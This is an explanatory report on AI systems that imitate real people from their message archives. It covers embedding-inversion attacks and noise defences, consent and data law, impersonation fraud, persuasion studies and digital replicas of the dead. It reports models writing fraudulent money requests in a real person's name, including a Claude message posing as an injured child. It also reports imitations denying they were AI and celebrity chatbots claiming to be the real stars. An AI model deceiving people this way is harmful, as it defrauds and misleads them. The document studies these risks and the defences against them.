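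A vector averaged over a whole history should reveal much less of the wording. Suppose a person's two messages have the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is also the average of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) and of infinitely many other pairs. With a hundred messages, each contributes only 1% of the average, and the attacker can't check a guess about one message without knowing the other 99. Averaging hides the person's traits less well, because it preserves what the messages have in common, such as a favourite subject or a way of writing.

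This protection fails if the attacker obtains the average both before and after the person adds a message. If one number in the vector averages 0.50 over four messages and 0.54 over five, the new message's number must be 5 × 0.54 − 4 × 0.50 = 0.70. Repeating this for every number gives the new message's vector, which the attacker can try to turn back into text. The subtraction doesn't work directly on systems that combine messages with attention, as Personality Latents does.

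No published attack appears to have recovered text from a vector averaged over a person's history or from a per-user adapter. Adapters seem more vulnerable because they contain far more numbers and tend to memorise their training text when there is little of it. An attacker who stole one could attach it to the language model it was made for and generate text until the model repeated some of the person's text.

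Someone who can only chat with the imitation may still see parts of the archive. Retrieval-based systems put real passages in the prompt, and telling the model not to quote them doesn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3 Pro reused whole sentences from people's reviews even when the prompt forbade it. In the Personal Imitation Game, a researcher watched every session and could stop it if the model revealed private information. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the model never did, but the conversations were short and on impersonal topics.

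### The other people in the archive

The 2,949 other people in the archive for the Personal Imitation Game had not explicitly agreed to its use. The author wrote 38.9% of the messages, and the others wrote the remaining 265,000 or so. Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer, which suggests that many of these people barely knew him. The system needed their messages because a reply like "no way, when?" means little without the message it answers.

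Wellyanto and colleagues took more precautions than most private users would. Only the author read the original messages, which never left his device. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced each name with a code and deleted the list linking codes to names. The cleaned messages then went to Google's servers for indexing and use in prompts, under terms that barred Google from using them to improve its products. At the end of the study, the researchers destroyed the messages and the index, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

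Removing names from the messages makes the imitation worse, since the model can no longer produce a particular friend's name, and it doesn't make the messages anonymous. A friend recognized the author from a trip to New Orleans, and the same detail could identify the other people on that trip. Authorship software may also be able to match messages without names to other texts by the same writer.

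The owner of a message archive can rarely ask everyone whose messages it contains for permission afterwards. While sorting the archive, the author reread messages from former partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had died.

### ChatGPT and Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app on Mac computers. It can search old conversations, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. The plugin gives an AI system the kind of archive needed to imitate the user, though it isn't designed for imitation. It reads messages from the user's own computer, and the Personal Imitation Game likewise used iMessages from its author's computer.

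MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists the permissions the plugin needs, including access to contact names and the computer's full disk. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports OpenAI's assurances that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when a request calls for them, and does not automatically upload or index the user's message history. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, OpenAI told TechCrunch that message content stays on the user's computer and is not saved to its servers, though users can choose to save conversation data to the cloud.

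Messages stored on a user's computer may still be processed elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that a model has to summarise the messages, and that the release notes didn't specify which parts of a conversation leave the computer for this. It also reports that users can turn off the approval step for outgoing messages, and that OpenAI acknowledges some tasks can disable it.

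Most of the criticism concerned the other people in the conversation. The user has to approve the plugin, but the others do not have to agree and are not notified, and one member of a group chat can expose everyone's messages. Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought the word too strong, because spyware works without the user's permission, but he agreed that the risk was significant. Both explained that end-to-end encryption does not help, because it protects messages only as they travel between devices and the plugin reads them after they arrive.

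The plugin makes years of conversation searchable, including things both people have forgotten. People could already show a friend's messages to someone else, but a screenshot reveals only a few chosen lines. The difference is mostly one of scale, which matters for imitation because copying someone's manner usually takes more than a few lines, and several years of messages may be enough.

Anthropic offered such access before OpenAI did. Its *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes an extension, added to the company's directory in March, that lets Claude read and send messages through the same app. OpenAI also connected ChatGPT to Apple's iCloud mail and calendar in October, according to MacRumors.

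### Contextual integrity and the household exemption

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, offers a way to describe the privacy objection to the plugin. On this view, people share information with expectations that depend on the setting, and passing it into a setting with different expectations can violate privacy even if it was never secret. The objection is hard to express if privacy means secrecy, since the user already knew everything in the messages. A woman who texts a friend about her diagnosis expects the friend to know, and perhaps the friend's partner, but she doesn't expect a company to process the message or a chatbot to use it when replying to other people in her friend's voice.

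Wellyanto and colleagues apply the theory to message archives. A private conversation and an AI service have different rules about how long data is kept, whether it can be used to train a model and who can demand it in court. Agreeing to the conversation's rules therefore doesn't mean agreeing to the service's. The theory leaves room for disagreement about what people expect, and those expectations may change as assistants that read messages become common.

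European data protection law handles the same situation differently, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to what an individual does with personal data for purely personal or household purposes. Without this household exemption, keeping an address book or rereading old letters could create legal duties towards everyone in them. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that the exemption only places such activities outside the regulation and doesn't amount to permission from the other people. It probably wouldn't cover a research system like theirs.

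The exemption also protects only the individual. Under its preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such processing. A user who searches old texts for a restaurant's name may therefore have no duties under the GDPR, while a company that receives those texts does. If the software runs only on the user's computer and sends nothing back, it is less clear that any company is processing the friend's data.

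The researchers propose that messaging platforms manage consent, because a platform can notify the other person, let them refuse for one conversation and withdraw access later. The August plugin shows how hard this would be to enforce, since it reads a copy of the messages already on the user's disk. With old archives, requiring everyone's consent would exclude messages from anyone who has died or lost touch, while letting people opt out would help only those who find out that the archive exists.

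### Keeping data on the device, and adding noise

If the archive, the vector and the whole model are stored on one device, the operator has nothing to read. Large models often don't fit on a phone, so some designs run the first layers there and send the resulting vectors to a server for the rest. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that the server can recover text from these vectors. Vectors from deeper layers are harder to read, so the attack first converts them into something closer to ordinary text embeddings, then uses a language model to write out the text. It scored 38% to 75% in different settings. In one example, it used vectors from after the twentieth layer to recover, word for word, a remark about making boats at the weekend.

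Rounding the numbers in a vector, or adding random noise to them, makes recovery harder. Seputis and colleagues found that both defences worked against vec2text, and that rounding to 8 bits also preserved search quality. However, they used attack networks that other researchers had trained on exact vectors. An attacker who trained new networks on rounded or noisy vectors might recover more.

Noise can also come with a mathematical guarantee, called local differential privacy. For any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs, a noisy method M must satisfy:

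P(M(x) in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in O)

A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks a noisy vector is equally likely to come from Ann or Ben. With ε = 1, seeing the vector can raise the probability of either to at most 2.72/3.72, or 73%, whatever method the attacker uses. But a vector with this much noise works poorly for imitation, because one that could plausibly be Ben's can't make a model sound much like Ann.

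Researchers therefore often use a weaker version, in which the limit is e^(ε × d) and d is the distance between the two inputs. With ε = 1, the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to only 52% for two texts at a distance of 0.1, but to 98% at a distance of 4. Such noise can hide which of two similar sentences someone wrote, but it is much less effective at hiding whether they are a British student or a Texan lawyer if the vectors of such people are far apart.

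*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users choose which information to protect, such as names or illnesses. The method compares sentences with and without that information to find which numbers in the vector depend on it, then adds most of the noise to those numbers. Against three kinds of attack, the resulting vectors leaked less and remained more useful than those from two methods that spread noise evenly.

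The method gives little protection to information it isn't asked to hide, so a person who asks it to hide their illness may still reveal their age. Tsai and colleagues describe their guarantee as equivalent to that of evenly spread noise up to constant factors, but these factors can be large. With the minimum noise they set, the effective ε can be up to 1,000 times larger for parts of the vector that the method treats as harmless.

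### Deleting a person

How completely an operator can delete a person's data depends on where the system stores it. If the system only retrieves passages, the operator can delete the person's messages and their index entries, and the model can no longer use them. Wellyanto and colleagues list retrieval without training as one of their safeguards. If the operator has trained a per-user adapter on the conversations, removing one friend's messages requires retraining the adapter, which takes far less work than retraining the language model.

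A person's influence is harder to remove from the Speaker Model. Deleting their row from its table removes their vector, but their replies also adjusted the weights that all speakers share. Suppose a user who had said they lived in England asks for deletion. After the operator removes the row, the shared weights still give "England" a high score for similar vectors, partly because of that user's replies. The model therefore still answers "England" for a user with a similar vector who never said where they lived.

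After a person's row is deleted, their remaining influence on the shared weights is usually tiny, since they are one of 74,003 people, and it reveals nothing specific about them unless the model has memorised their text. Li, Song and Fan cite earlier work that recovered private training data from language models, so a phone number memorised in the shared weights could still be exposed after the row is gone.

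The surest remedy is to retrain the shared weights without the person's data. For the 2016 model, that would have taken another month of computing for each request or batch of requests. An operator could test a faster method by checking that the person's real replies are no more probable under the resulting model than under one retrained without the data.

Retraining also requires a record of whose messages went into the model. The 2016 data listed a speaker and an addressee for each exchange, so the operator could find both. Removing the names from a private archive may destroy the link between a person and their messages. The Personal Imitation Game deleted that link to protect its author's correspondents, so one person's messages would have been hard to find if that person had asked for their removal.

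## Impersonation and manipulation by a familiar voice

People judge a message partly by who sent it. Most people would ignore a stranger who texted to ask for $500, but many would send it to a sister, because years of contact have led them to trust her. Anyone who can pass as the sister benefits from that trust.

An impersonator can use a model that replies in a specific person's voice to commit fraud, by asking for money or passwords in that person's name, or to spread statements the person never made. A company or campaign could also try to change listeners' opinions with a chatbot that sounds like someone they trust, or like the listeners themselves. Official figures exist for losses from fraud, but few experiments have studied copied style. Large experiments have studied persuasion, but they did not use a familiar person's voice.

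### Requests for money

Shi and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model passed as the real person in 44% of chats, also tested whether their models would ask for money in that person's name. Every model eventually complied with this kind of deception, including inventing an emergency. Many refused a direct request, so their safety training had some effect, but it did not prevent the deception in every scenario.

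In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a message to a mother, posing as her child after a car accident. The message described a concussion, mentioned that the parents had helped buy the car the year before, and asked for help with medical bills of over $2,000. Personal details like the car make such a message more believable than a generic plea. Shi and colleagues show what models will write, but they don't report how often real relatives would pay.

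The fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing. For the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues paid about four cents per model call. Computing costs are therefore no obstacle to a fraudster. A large archive of someone's private messages is harder to get, but someone who breaks into the victim's messaging account may get both the archive and the ability to write from that account.

### What phishing studies have measured

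Phishing messages trick people into sending money or revealing information, and spear phishing targets a particular person. The closest evidence from real inboxes is a study of 9,000 people at a large university. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), AI-written emails sent from inside the organisation were as effective as emails by communications professionals. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) adds that the AI emails were particularly successful when they used internal information. These results are evidence that a plausible sender and inside knowledge help phishing succeed, but the study did not measure what imitating a particular colleague's style would add.

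More recent studies have asked people to judge such messages. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compared messages that differed in workplace detail (four levels), apparent sender, and whether they mentioned a coworker. Participants knew the messages were simulated and rated how convincing they were. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious AI-written emails seemed compared with real phishing emails, because testing targeted attacks on their intended victims raises serious ethical concerns.

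People who know they are rating phishing messages may be more careful than they would be when busy at work. Workplace detail also differs from style, since an email can name the right project and still sound nothing like the colleague who supposedly wrote it. No published experiment appears to have kept the sender and request the same and changed only whether the message copied the sender's style.

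### What the official figures count

People reported about $16 billion in fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, the most in any year so far. Impostor scams accounted for $3.5 billion of this and nearly one in three fraud reports, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. Agostino (2026), in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*, attributes $1 billion to scammers posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to those posing as government agencies. More than half of the impostor-scam losses therefore came from scams in an institution's name, which do not require imitating a particular person's style.

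The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $3 billion in 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI also counted AI-related fraud for the first time, with a total of $893 million from 22,364 complaints (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026).

Most of that money, $632 million, went to investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-related losses from business email compromise at just over $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that crime. This figure combines AI-generated emails with cloned voices, so it doesn't show how much either cost alone. It also doesn't show how many of the emails copied a real person's style. The FBI said its AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

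British figures have the same gap. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that people lost £576.4 million in 2025 through payments that criminals tricked them into making, 19% more than the year before. The article reports that AI has made it easier to mimic friends and relatives, but gives no separate figure for this. According to Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer*, the bank's reports of scams in the tax authority's name rose by 63% in the year to June 2026, and those in Amazon's name by 27%. Reports of impersonation scams as a whole fell by 3%, so some other kinds must have become less common.

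### How much a copied style adds

These figures support a sceptical view of the danger. Criminals already take billions of dollars a year without copying anyone's manner of writing. In a message from "your son", a new phone can explain the unfamiliar number and panic can explain the unusual wording. A fake bank alert can go to millions of people, whereas a personal imitation requires a separate archive for each person. Friends also notice mistakes, as they did in the Personal Imitation Game.

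But those friends knew that one of the two players was an impostor, whereas people in ordinary conversation tend to assume that others are who they claim to be. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that an imitation that goes undetected in their game would therefore probably pass more easily in everyday use. The judges in the test by Shi and colleagues may also have been unusually hard to fool, because most were computer science students in their early twenties with some experience of AI. An older relative who seldom texts the person would be less familiar with both AI and the person's messages.

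Both experiments used harmless topics, and a request for money could make people more suspicious. Someone who accepts small talk from a model may still phone to check before sending $2,000, so the 44% pass rate is not an estimate of how often this kind of fraud would succeed. Copied style probably adds little to mass fraud. It is likely to matter more when the recipient would question an oddly worded message, or when the deception has to last for several exchanges.

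### Statements the person never made

Gupta and Ishihara warn that someone could use a model to write disinformation in a person's style, leaving that person to take the blame. In the British murder cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, the perpetrators did a similar thing without AI, sending text messages in the victims' style to mislead investigators. They had to reproduce the victims' habits themselves, whereas a language model can pick up many such habits from a few samples.

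*Network Intrusion Detection* cites a 2023 article about a convincing AI-generated email exchange in which company executives appeared to discuss how to cover up financial deficits. Fake emails like these could damage the executives or their company even if nobody who knows them is fooled. Most people have never read an executive's private emails, so they can't compare the style. They also can't question the supposed author, unlike someone who receives a request for money.

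To strangers, the style of a fake message may matter less than whether its story fits what they already believe. Style matters more to journalists, colleagues or investigators who compare the text with the person's real writing. The possibility of fakes also lets people who did write something damaging deny it more plausibly.

### Persuasion by a voice the listener trusts

Chatbots can be very persuasive without imitating anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On political issues, AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised donations by 21.3 pence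 and talking to canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

All the persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. They cite research on friends texting each other about voting as evidence that a relationship can make a message unusually effective. An imitation of a friend might benefit from the same effect, but they did not test one.

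Their results also suggest that imitating a friend would make some of AI's usual methods harder to use. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants also found the limited version more human-like. A model posing as a friend would have to write short messages at a normal pace, so it would probably lose the advantage of writing more. Whether the friend's credibility would make up for this is unknown.

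Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a different kind of familiarity in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for four weeks before any persuasion began, partly so that they would come to trust it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of one question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

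Users were familiar with the chatbot, but it did not imitate anyone they knew. Those who already trusted it shifted more than those who did not (0.060 compared with 0.021), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish whether trust in the speaker makes hidden persuasion more effective.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up, so 40% of the users never encountered the argument. An imitated friend might avoid this problem, since a friend can mention politics unprompted without seeming strange. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the argument. More opportunities to bring up the subject would not be enough if the argument were only a passing remark.

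### Sounding like the listener

A system can also copy the user's way of writing. People who get on well tend to use similar function words (such as "the", "of" and "I"), so a chatbot that matched its user's style might seem more trustworthy. Brandt and Wang (2025) tested this in *The Adaptation Paradox*, using ten-minute chats with 162 American adults. One version of the chatbot kept a steady, friendly style, while the other adjusted its style at every turn to match the user's last five messages.

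Users of the matching version were less satisfied and found it less personal. They trusted it slightly less, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). They even rated the steady version as better at adapting to them, by 4.14 to 3.74 on a five-point scale. Brandt and Wang suggest that the constant adjustments made the chatbot's personality seem incoherent.

This is a weak test of whether similarity itself builds trust, because the two versions matched their users' function words about equally well on average. The adjustments only stopped the match from declining as the chat went on. A system with a user vector computed from the listener's past messages could resemble the listener from the start and keep the same style throughout. Brandt and Wang did not test such a chatbot.

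Other evidence is mixed and less direct. In the interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who used AI for emotional support said its ability to follow their instructions and adapt was important for trust. Some liked the AI using words like "mate" or "brother", and it also picked up expressions like "lol" from their messages. But interviews can't show that the matching caused the trust, and some users had asked for a more conversational tone.

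In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) ran an experiment with 407 people in which an assistant argued against expert recommendations. People who trusted the assistant more were easier to persuade, but neither tailoring its messages to their situation nor making it warmer increased persuasion through trust. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that persuaders were usually more persuasive when they shared more of the listener's background, but both persuaders and listeners were language models, so the result may not apply to people.

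None of these experiments shows that users are more likely to do what a chatbot asks when it copies their style. But the null results shouldn't be extended to the voice of someone the user knows. Copying the user's own style may make a chatbot seem pleasant or slightly odd, but passing as the user's sister misleads the user about who is asking.

### Checks that recipients can make

In the test by Shi and colleagues, judges who asked about current events or the other person's surroundings consistently identified the AI. In a conversation about watching football, for example, a question about the recent Super Bowl halftime show was useful. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work because the models stayed in character and deflected. Tricks meant to make a model ignore its instructions were generally less effective, partly because judges relied on outdated ones.

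Shi and colleagues don't give a success rate for these questions, and their models had no access to current information. Many chatbots can now search the web, as the one in the study by Velez and colleagues could, so a question about a public event is probably a weaker check than it was. A question about something the two people recently did together is better, especially if neither of them wrote about it. If two friends arranged last night's dinner by text, an impostor who had those messages could answer a question about the restaurant. A vague answer doesn't prove that the speaker is an impostor, since judges sometimes mistook the real person for an AI.

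People who check a suspicious message through a second channel don't have to judge its style. In its advice on fake messages about unpaid road tolls, the FTC (2026) tells people to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real, not the contact details in the message. Similarly, someone who gets a suspicious message from a relative can call the number they already have saved for that relative. This works however good the written imitation is, unless the impostor also controls the relative's phone. An incoming call is weaker confirmation, because the caller could be using a cloned voice. No experiment discussed here measured how often people under pressure make this check.

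Training may help people resist persuasive AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people learned about language models by playing the part of one. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI were 0.58 times those of people who had not taken the lesson. If half of the untrained group agreed to a request, about 37% of the trained group would. The scenarios included requests for donations and payments. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it may not apply to requests that seem to come from a relative.

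### Limits on models and comparison afterwards

Providers can train their models to refuse fraudulent requests, but Shi and colleagues' results show that a refusal in one conversation doesn't guarantee a refusal in another. Their most convincing imitation used Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so the developer can't monitor or block copies running on other people's computers.

Providers also find it hard to recognise misuse, because they usually can't tell whether the writing samples belong to the user or to someone else. Many people want help drafting emails in their own style, and a student may have a good reason to ask a parent for money. Wellyanto and colleagues recommend separate controls on what a personal agent can do, such as human approval for financial commitments, because users can get round instructions in a prompt. They also suggest a way for platforms to verify that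 an agent is authorised to act for a particular person. These measures would make legitimate agents safer, but a criminal could still generate a message with the model and send it by hand.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect hidden political persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. This method should work better for a public chatbot than for a private imitation, whose messages may be visible only to the victim.

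After a deception, investigators can compare the disputed text with the person's real writing. Gupta and Ishihara found that for most of the models they tested, the generated reviews formed groups largely separate from the real reviewers' texts. They also trained software to distinguish human writing from the output of the six models. The reviews were much longer than a typical text message, and the models had only been prompted, so the method may work less well on short messages from a model fine-tuned on someone's chats. Forensic comparison comes too late to stop a payment, but it is more useful for someone accused of writing a message they didn't write, who can provide their genuine messages.

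## Replicas made without consent, and what the law covers

A digital replica is a deployed system that speaks as a particular real person. That person can be wronged even when every user knows the replica is software. They may have refused, not known about it, or died before anyone could ask. Fraud and fake statements, by contrast, work only if someone mistakes the model for the person.

### Four replicas

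Roman Mazurenko, a Belarusian entrepreneur, died in November 2015 after a car hit him in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda ran a chatbot company and had years of his text messages. Ten friends and relatives, including his parents, contributed theirs, bringing the total to more than 8,000 lines. Kuyda left out messages she thought too personal. Her engineers trained a neural network on 30 million lines of Russian and tuned it to use Mazurenko's words whenever they fitted. Most replies drew on the general Russian text instead, because his words usually didn't fit. Kuyda opened the chatbot to the public in May 2016.

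People who knew Mazurenko disagreed about the chatbot. His mother told the journalist Casey Newton that it was helping her get to know her son better, according to Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016), which excerpts Newton's article for The Verge. His father found it hard to read replies from a program, especially when they were wrong. Four friends told Kuyda that the project disturbed them and refused to use it. Mazurenko had left no will, but he had once proposed a new kind of cemetery, with memorial trees and a digital display about each dead person. He wrote in the proposal that customers cared more about preserving their "virtual identity" than about embalming. Friends thought the chatbot would have delighted him. This is some evidence of what he would have wanted, but it isn't consent, and few people leave that much evidence of their wishes.

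In October 2024, Drew Crecente received a Google alert about a Character.AI chatbot with the full name and yearbook photograph of his daughter, Jennifer Ann Crecente. Her ex-boyfriend had killed her in 2006, when she was 18. *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (The Washington Post, 2024) reports that a user of the site made the chatbot, and that its profile described her as a video game journalist. The user did not have the family's consent. Her father thought the description might be an AI error, since her uncle had founded a video game news site. The company deleted the chatbot after the family complained. By then it had received 69 inquiries, according to the Daily Dot.

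These reports contain no evidence that the chatbot drew on anything Jennifer had written. Her father said its inaccuracies were irrelevant, because he was distressed that a company might make money from a chatbot in his murdered daughter's name. A more accurate imitation wouldn't have addressed that objection, and might have been harder for him to bear.

In 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. People had interacted more than 10 million times with that employee's chatbots, some of which were invented characters. Meta's rules forbade "direct impersonation", but a spokesman said celebrity characters were acceptable if the company labelled them as parodies. Some had no label.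 In Reuters' tests, the chatbots often made sexual advances and insisted that they were the real stars, which would undermine a parody label.

The main dispute of 2026 was over Grammarly's Expert Review, a $12-a-month tool that commented on users' drafts under the names of well-known writers, living and dead. Newton, who had reported on the Mazurenko chatbot ten years earlier, learned in March that he was one of them. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, he describes testing the tool on a colleague's article. Under the name of the investigative reporter John Carreyrou, it suggested that she open with sensory details such as chalk dust in the air. Its advice under the name of the journalist Kara Swisher was nothing like the edits Swisher gives him.

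Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, first offered to let writers opt out by email. Dead writers couldn't do so, and neither could living writers who didn't know the tool was using their names, according to Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers*. Within days, the company withdrew the tool and the journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action. One suggestion in her name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*. Angwin said that advice like this could end a journalist's career.

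Newton concedes that any chatbot will edit "the way Casey Newton would" if a user asks. He thinks Grammarly's conduct was worse because it chose the names itself and sold access to them, but he calls the distinction narrower than he would like. The distinction matters legally because the law addresses the sale of a person's name more fully than imitation of their style.

### What is wrong if nobody is deceived

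*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four roles: the target whom the model imitates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it, and the interactor who deals with it. One person can have several roles, as Kuyda did when she created, operated and talked to the Mazurenko chatbot. The ethical questions depend on who has which role, and they are hardest when the target has none of the other three.

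In one example from McIlroy-Young and colleagues, a job candidate practises dozens of times on a private model of the interviewer, trying a boastful manner and then a modest one, and learns that the interviewer owns two dogs and had a difficult divorce. Getting to know someone normally carries some risk, because they learn about you too, but the model removes that risk for the candidate alone. The candidate could use the practice to present real strengths more clearly, which might suit both of them. But the researchers point out that it could equally teach the candidate to make up for a lack of merit, without the interviewer knowing.

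A replica can also reproduce what people value in someone and so replace them. In one example, a tutoring company substitutes a model for its most popular tutor when she is ill, finds that parents are just as happy, and stops employing her. She has a stronger claim to be asked and paid than someone whose job is automated in the ordinary way, because the company used her own manner to replace her rather than automating work that many people could do.

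Replicas may do more damage to a person's reputation as they improve. Users blame the software when a crude imitation makes an offensive remark, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that if the imitation is accurate, people will tend to attribute the remark to the target, because the model has been right about so much else. Present systems could easily cause this harm, since they reproduce style better than judgement. A friend who recognises the jokes and the punctuation may also attribute to the person an opinion they never held.

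In a 2023 study, Lee, Ma, Kim and Yoon used eight imagined scenarios to ask 20 people what they feared about AI clones, some of which might copy appearance as well as conversation. Yoon's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks* describes three groups of fears. Participants worried that a clone could exploit or displace them, that being copied would make them feel less unique, and that people close to them would become too attached to a clone or remember them wrongly because of it. A study of 20 people reacting to hypothetical cases can show what sorts of worries arise, but not how common they are or whether using a real clone would confirm them.

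In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) distinguish three parties to a replica of a dead person: the person whose data the system uses, the person who inherits the data, and the person who talks to the replica. Their scenarios show how these parties' interests can conflict. In one, a woman enjoys a chatbot of her grandmother until it starts to recommend a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. In another, a dying man secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription so that his adult children can talk to a replica of him. One of them finds the messages exhausting but can't stop the service because the contract was their father's. The father consented fully but wronged the child who received the messages. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from both the person being replicated and the person who will talk to the replica,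 a dignified way to retire a replica, and a restriction to adult users.

Most people think a promise to someone still holds after that person dies, and the law enforces wills. Even if the dead can't be hurt and only the living matter, people alive now have an interest in what will happen to their messages. If anyone can turn a private archive into a chatbot after its owner dies, some people will write less freely.

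### The case for replicas

Many of these objections weaken when people make replicas of themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine a system that answers a person's email as they would, and another that their grandchildren could ask for advice long after the person's death. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of a chess coach who lets thousands of students play against a model of him at a discount and charges more for a game against himself. He agrees to the copying and earns money from it, and his students know whether they are paying to play him or the model.

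Delegated correspondence is less simple, because part of a message's value is the effort behind it. A thank-you note may mean less if its sender never saw it, even if it matches their style exactly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether someone deceives their correspondents by setting their model to be more polite than they are. People already ask friends to soften an angry email, so this seems harmless in a single message. But in a long exchange that the sender never reads, the correspondent may come to like a person who is more polite than the real sender.

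The argument from remembrance rests on some mourners' accounts of their own experience. One of Mazurenko's friends, who had never asked him for advice while he was alive, asked the chatbot for it and felt he knew Mazurenko better afterwards. Kuyda read chat logs that users had agreed to share and concluded that the chatbot's main purpose was to listen. Many people used it to say things they had never had time to tell Mazurenko.

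James Vlahos, an American journalist, recorded twelve long conversations with his father, who had lung cancer. He planned to turn the 91,970 recorded words into a book, but used them to make a "Dadbot" instead. Sisto reports in *Chatting With the Dead* that Vlahos still chats with it and that it softens his loss. When he asks the Dadbot where it is, it answers that it is a bot and probably on a server in San Francisco. Vlahos built it with a tool for scripting fictional characters. Because he drew on interviews his father had chosen to give, the bot could preserve family stories without using private messages to other people.

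These accounts come from people who chose to build or use a chatbot, and they can't show how the same people would have grieved without one. One of Mazurenko's closest friends feared that such systems would let people hide from their grief. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) argues, without evidence from a trial, that a faithful replica of a dead person is "optimized to be hard to disbelieve", which may not be in a mourner's interest. Greater fidelity counts as progress on every measure used to test these models, but a mourner may be better off with an imitation that is easy to stop using. A searchable archive of what the person really said might provide most of the practical benefit, and it can't invent advice.

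### What the main laws protect

The main laws apply to things connected with a person's manner of writing, such as a name, a face or a stored message, but none protects the manner of writing itself.

| Law or proposal | Does it reach a text-only imitation? | Private individuals | The dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice that a chatbot is AI | Yes, but it requires only the notice | Yes | Yes |
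| EU AI Act, deepfake label | No | Yes | Not excluded |
| GDPR | Yes, if it uses personal data | Yes | No, but member states may add rules |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50 | Only through a name or other listed feature, used in trade | Yes | No |
| California common law | Possibly, if it uses the person's identity commercially | Yes | Separate statute, for identities with commercial value |
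| US NO FAKES bill (2025 version) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Danish likeness proposal (2025) | No | Yes | Yes, for 50 years |
| Chinese draft on human-like AI (2025) | Yes, for services to the public | Mainly protects users | No specific right |

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty protects the person using the chatbot, so a replica that introduces itself as "an AI version of Ann" complies even if Ann objects. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, but defines these as images, audio or video. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Providers must also mark synthetic text in a machine-readable way, although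 the Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time to comply. The mark identifies the text as artificial but does not identify the person whose voice it copies.

The GDPR gives the target more protection, because it covers any information about an identifiable living person. Messages clearly qualify, and a user vector computed from them very probably does too. The person can ask for a copy, object to the use and often have the data erased. These rights end at death under the regulation, but member states can extend them. France, for instance, lets people leave instructions for handling their data after they die.

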